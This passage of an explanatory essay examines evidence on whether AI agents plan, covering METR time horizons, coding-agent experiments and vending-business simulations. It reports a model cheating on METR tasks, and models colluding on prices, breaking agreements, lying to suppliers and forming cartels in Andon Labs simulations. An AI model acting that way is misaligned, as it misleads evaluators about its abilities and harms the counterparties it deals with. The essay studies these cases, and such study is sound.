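Finally, PDDL gives the model a complete and accurate world model, which few jobs provide. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games released in March 2026, gives the player no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by experimenting. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. By then, language models could already match competition-winning planners on problems with written rules. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites reports from the summer that Claude Opus 5 had since taken the ARC-AGI-3 record.

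## AI agents on long real-world tasks

Planning tests give the AI agent the rules. But an engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug often doesn't know what caused it, let alone how to fix it, so the agent has to find out as it works. As of late 2026, agents complete a good deal of such work without help, most visibly in software. They may do this by planning, or by trying something, reading the error message and trying again.

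### How a software agent works

A software agent is a language model inside a program, often called a harness, that lets the model act on a computer. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes its reasoning and requests a tool, for example to open a file. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the text, which the model then uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

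*Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) describes one such agent, Codev, which resembles Anthropic's Claude Code. Codev has eight tools. One runs commands, three find and read files, two change files, one loads stored instructions for particular kinds of work, and the last, TodoWrite, keeps a written task list. When the text grows too long, the harness condenses it.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The agent might write a to-do list: reproduce the double charge, find the cause, fix it and run the tests. It places a test order and learns from the log that the page sends the order again when the network is slow, so it adds an item about slow networks to the list. The agent may never have compared this list with another, and nothing in the harness forces the agent to follow it. The system has no explicit planner, so if the agent plans, it does so in its written reasoning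 or in the model's internal activity.

### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes a skilled person, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon refers to human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

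METR (2026) introduced its current task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, when the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the collection nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the collection can't reliably measure much longer horizons.

METR had another problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its June report, because the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, but even the lowest is longer than a normal working day. Developers have since released stronger models.

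OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's own researchers gave to agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by kind of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but 25% for inference code, the software that runs finished models.

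These percentages cover only the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give agents. The doubling since March understates the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder tasks as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks suited agents.

The success rates don't show whether planning explains the gap between the two kinds of task. Changing inference code may need more planning because a change can affect many other parts of the system, whereas watching a training run may mostly mean recognising known signs of trouble. But the tasks probably also differ in how much code the agent has to understand and how easily it can check its work.

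### Why a long task may need little planning

If a program has 20 faults and each one stops it with an error message, an agent could fix the first fault, run the program again, read the next message, and repeat. This might take a person a day, but no step requires thinking ahead beyond the current error.

Feedback can also make up for poor judgement. Suppose an agent has 20 faults to fix, each attempted repair has a 30% chance of working, and the agent can undo failed attempts. With one attempt per fault, it has practically no chance of fixing them all. With ten attempts per fault it has a 56% chance, and with twenty a 98% chance. The agent can then do a day's work without predicting anything. Time horizons therefore measure how much work agents can do, but are little evidence of how they do it.

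Trial and error has limits, though. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Assunção (2026) ran a small pilot in which the same model attempted the same software issues several times. The model often solved an issue in some runs and failed in others, so retrying could often help, but it did not help with issues beyond the model's ability.

The feedback may also be uninformative. In *Predict the Product, Not the Observation*, Yu (2026) points out that an agent gets the same confirmation after editing a file whether or not the edit fixes the bug, and that the agent's own tests can disagree with the official ones. Some defects appear only long after the agent has finished. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) introduces Foresight-SWE, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents anticipate and prevent such defects while writing code, and concludes that they don't.

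Evidence from inside the models looks more favourable to planning at first. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trained probes on the activations of two medium-sized models as they worked on code. The probes could predict properties the program would have up to about 25 steps later, before the agent had written the edits in between.

But a probe can predict a result that the agent has no plan for, as Hanna and Ameisen's number sequence illustrated. Assunção's study suggests how this could happen with code. A score based only on how hard an issue was for other models ranked failed runs as riskier than successful ones 92% of the time. Methods that used the agent's partial run did so about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe might likewise predict that the code will work by detecting that the issue is easy. Intervening on what the probe detects would give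 stronger evidence of a plan.

### Agents that forecast before they act

A better way to measure what planning adds is to train similar agents with and without it. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the University of Maryland, comes closest to such an experiment. Before every action, its agents write a forecast of whether the next check will pass and whether the command will run without an error. They also mark whether they trust the forecast. Running the command then shows whether the forecast was right.

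They compared these agents with "reactive" ones, which reason and use tools but write no forecasts, and with "retrospective" ones, which also keep a summary of what has happened so far. All three kinds learned from the same recorded solutions and then practised on the same pool of tasks. The table gives the percentage of issues each kind solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

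| Agent | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Retrospective | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| Forecasting, without credit for single steps | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| Forecasting, with credit for single steps | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| The same, choosing among several actions | 28.6 | 48.6 | 57.8 |

One case shows how forecasting can prevent a faulty fix. A Python library for web requests crashed when a program passed it a certain kind of text. The reactive agent converted the text to bytes, which newer versions of Python reject. It saw the rejection but dismissed it as outside the issue and submitted the fix. The forecasting agent recognised that the bug affected only older Python and used an existing function that worked in both old and new versions.

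Forecasting agents beat reactive ones by 2.8 to 6.2 percentage points overall, but about half or more of that gain came from more detailed training feedback. Reactive agents learned only from whether they solved the whole task, while forecasting agents also got credit for individual steps when their trusted forecasts were correct. This extra feedback could improve an agent's choices without making it plan more when it acts.

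Only the agent in the last row clearly meets the three requirements for planning. When it predicts failure or has low confidence in its forecast, it generates three more possible actions, forecasts the result of each, and runs the most promising. This step added 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 points. For the smallest and largest models, the gain is less than the standard error of the repeated runs without the step, so it could be noise.

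Ge and colleagues measured the value of adding explicit forecasts and comparisons to an agent that might already plan a little. The experiment doesn't compare planning with no planning at all, because a reactive agent still reasons before it acts and may compare options as it does so.

The 32-billion-parameter forecasting agent also did better than its reactive counterpart outside software, scoring 80% against 63.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Ge and colleagues see this as evidence that foresight transfers to other subjects. But the competition has only 30 questions, so the difference is five answers, and a mathematics question has no environment that reacts to the solver. The training may have improved the model's general reasoning as well as its forecasts.

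PreVision, a method Yu reported in December 2026, trains agents to predict the state of the product, such as whether the code will pass the official tests and how the finished program will behave. Earlier methods mostly trained agents to predict the next tool output, which may only confirm that a file has changed. During training, PreVision inserts forecasts known to be correct into the agent's reasoning at important decisions. Success rates were 10.4 percentage points higher on one set of software tasks and 7.7 points higher on another than for agents trained only to do the tasks.

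PreVision's gains are larger than ANTE's, and it makes sense that a forecast of the finished product would be more useful than a forecast of the next message. But PreVision's gains, like ANTE's, reflect both better forecasts and whatever else the model learned from the extra reasoning.

### Training on the wrong outcomes

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prediction is what improves agents. They trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to predict what it would observe after an action in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They rewarded one copy for matching the true outcome and another for matching a real observation from a different moment, which was usually wrong. They rewarded a third copy by coin flip.

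| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| True outcomes | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Random rewards | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

Training on mismatched outcomes made the model's predictions much worse, yet the model kept nearly all of its improvement on the tasks. In that test, the game supplied a list of possible actions. Without the list, the copy with the most accurate predictions did worst of the three, solving 9.0% of tasks in one attempt. The copy trained on mismatched outcomes solved 14.5%, and the copy trained with random rewards solved 14.3%.

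Part of the explanation is that all three trained copies spent only 2–3% of their steps repeating themselves in loops, compared with about a quarter for the untrained model. They also considered alternative actions more often. In a sample of the model's reasoning, the share of steps in which it considered more than one action rose from 7.7% before training to 12.3% after training on true outcomes. The share also rose in the copies trained on mismatched outcomes and on random rewards.

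This result is in tension with *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where Alibaba's Qwen team reports large benefits from learning to predict. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phones, respond to actions. The model practised one prediction at a time, without using tools. The team then tested it as an agent, and its scores rose on all seven benchmarks.

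| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software issues) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| BFCL v4 (choosing and calling tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |
| QwenClawBench (digital office work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| Claw-Eval (digital office work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts online) | 33.4 | 46.2 |

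In one task the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages to the list's address. Before the extra training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would route a message before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the check came first, added the address to the list of known recipients, and succeeded. Across the command-line tasks, the accuracy of the model's explicit predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

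The Qwen team regards this as direct evidence that the gains come from predicting before acting. The mail example fits that explanation, but the comparison is with the same model before the extra training. On ALFWorld, training on wrong predictions, or even with random rewards, can produce large gains over such a baseline. A copy of the Qwen model trained on mismatched outcomes would be a fairer comparison. ANTE's comparison is stronger in this respect because its reactive agents had their own reinforcement learning. Che and colleagues worked with a much smaller model on much simpler tasks, so their result may not carry over to software, but it puts the burden of proof on those who attribute the gains to prediction.

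The Qwen team also used a world model as a practice environment. An agent that practised with a simulated search engine in an invented world scored 50.3% on WideSearch, compared with 45.6% for one that practised with a real search engine. The simulated engine was designed to keep full answers out of its result snippets, and the agent learned to open about 4 pages per task instead of 2.5, while the agent that used the real engine learned to open only 1.5. Opening pages can be a simple habit, so an agent can benefit from a world model in training without planning during real tasks. Most of MuZero's benefit from planning also came in training.

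### Work in which each attempt is expensive

Predictions should matter more when trying something takes hours. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, studied agents that design machine-learning systems. Such an agent normally has to write a solution, train it and check the score to find out whether an idea is good. The researchers' agent instead predicts which ideas are promising and runs only those. It reached good solutions six times as fast as an agent that had to run everything, and its results were 6% better. Its predictions were right only 61.5% of the time, but that can be accurate enough to be useful when a prediction takes seconds and saves hours.

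Zhao (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, found a similar result for agents that improve themselves by changing their own instructions or code. Before a resource-intensive evaluation, the system predicts which tasks a proposed change would help or harm, and it can revise the change. It outperformed the same kind of system without forecasts in four fields, from programming to grading olympiad mathematics, with average performance up to 46% higher. The advantage remained when both systems could process the same amount of text, so it didn't come just from extra computation. These two results are the best evidence from AI agents for Carlsmith's argument that planning is worthwhile when attempts are scarce.

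An agent that has a world model may not use it. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, consider a shop with separate software for orders, payments, stock and shipping. Its records might show that payment always comes before shipping, but not whether the payment authorises the shipment or some hidden event triggers both. An agent trying to speed up an order needs to know which, so that it can predict what will happen if it intervenes.

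Song and Cai gave agents information about causal links. This helped most when the agents used structured tools, whose descriptions state what each tool requires and changes. In conversations and stories, agents often ignored a plain list of causes and effects unless a short cue made it relevant to the decision. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites another negative result as the reason for training prediction into the agent itself. Agents that could consult a world model as a tool had failed to use it to look ahead.

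### Simulated businesses and a real shop

Running a business offers fewer chances to retry than fixing software. An order for too much stock ties up money that the owner needs next month, and no error message appears when the order goes out. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test how an AI agent handles this when running a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent manages stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent. The score is the average of five runs.

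In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines and email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers.

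An agent that signs a price agreement and later undercuts it may have planned to do so when it signed. Or it may have signed because cooperation seemed sensible at the time, and cut its price later because sales were slow. Profit alone can't distinguish these cases, since the agent would charge the same price in both. The agent's reasoning from when it signed would help, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect what decides an action.

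Other results were worse. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a news tracker, reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. In a physical shop, an AI agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales but lost money on an event it took on for publicity. Accepting that loss could reflect either planning or poor business judgment.

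In an earlier experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a language model run a small real shop. The model could research suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase made no profit. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes this to mistakes that compounded and to discounts that customers exploited. If a drink costs the shop $3 and sells for $4, a 25% discount removes the whole profit, and every customer who hears about it will ask for the same. An agent needs very little planning to foresee this, although the discount looks harmless within a single conversation.

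The shop did better in the second phase, after the companies introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The business results show that agents can keep a business going for a long time, sometimes profitably, but not whether planning makes this possible, because none of them comes from comparing an agent that plans with a similar one that doesn't.

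### Planning as a stated aim of training

Developers now deliberately encourage agents to plan. The Qwen team writes that it wants an agent to simulate the consequences of a possible action before committing to it, which it calls "an internal planning step". Amazon researchers say in ANTE that they want coding agents to foresee the consequences of their actions, and they reward correct forecasts. Codev's harness includes planning instructions and a task-list tool.

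OpenAI's report has the broader aim of tracking how much agents speed up AI research and considering what this suggests about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. That aim plainly includes long, independent work, but an agent could do some of it by trial and error rather than by planning. The Alibaba and Amazon documents discuss planning more explicitly, but they describe particular research projects and don't establish how other companies train their leading models.

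To find out whether planning arises by accident, researchers need to study systems whose designers weren't trying to produce it, such as a language model that learned to prepare for a rhyme through training to predict text. Planning by an agent trained to forecast and compare actions wouldn't be evidence either way. As developers add forecasting to more of their training, researchers have fewer systems in which to study the question.

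However, agents also learn things their developers didn't intend. The copy of the ALFWorld model that got its rewards by coin flip began to weigh alternative actions more often, although the rewards didn't favour this. Carlsmith's worry that a system could use planning for things its training never rewarded also applies to agents that developers train to plan. An agent that learned to look ahead while repairing software could also do so when negotiating with a rival over the price of a soft drink.
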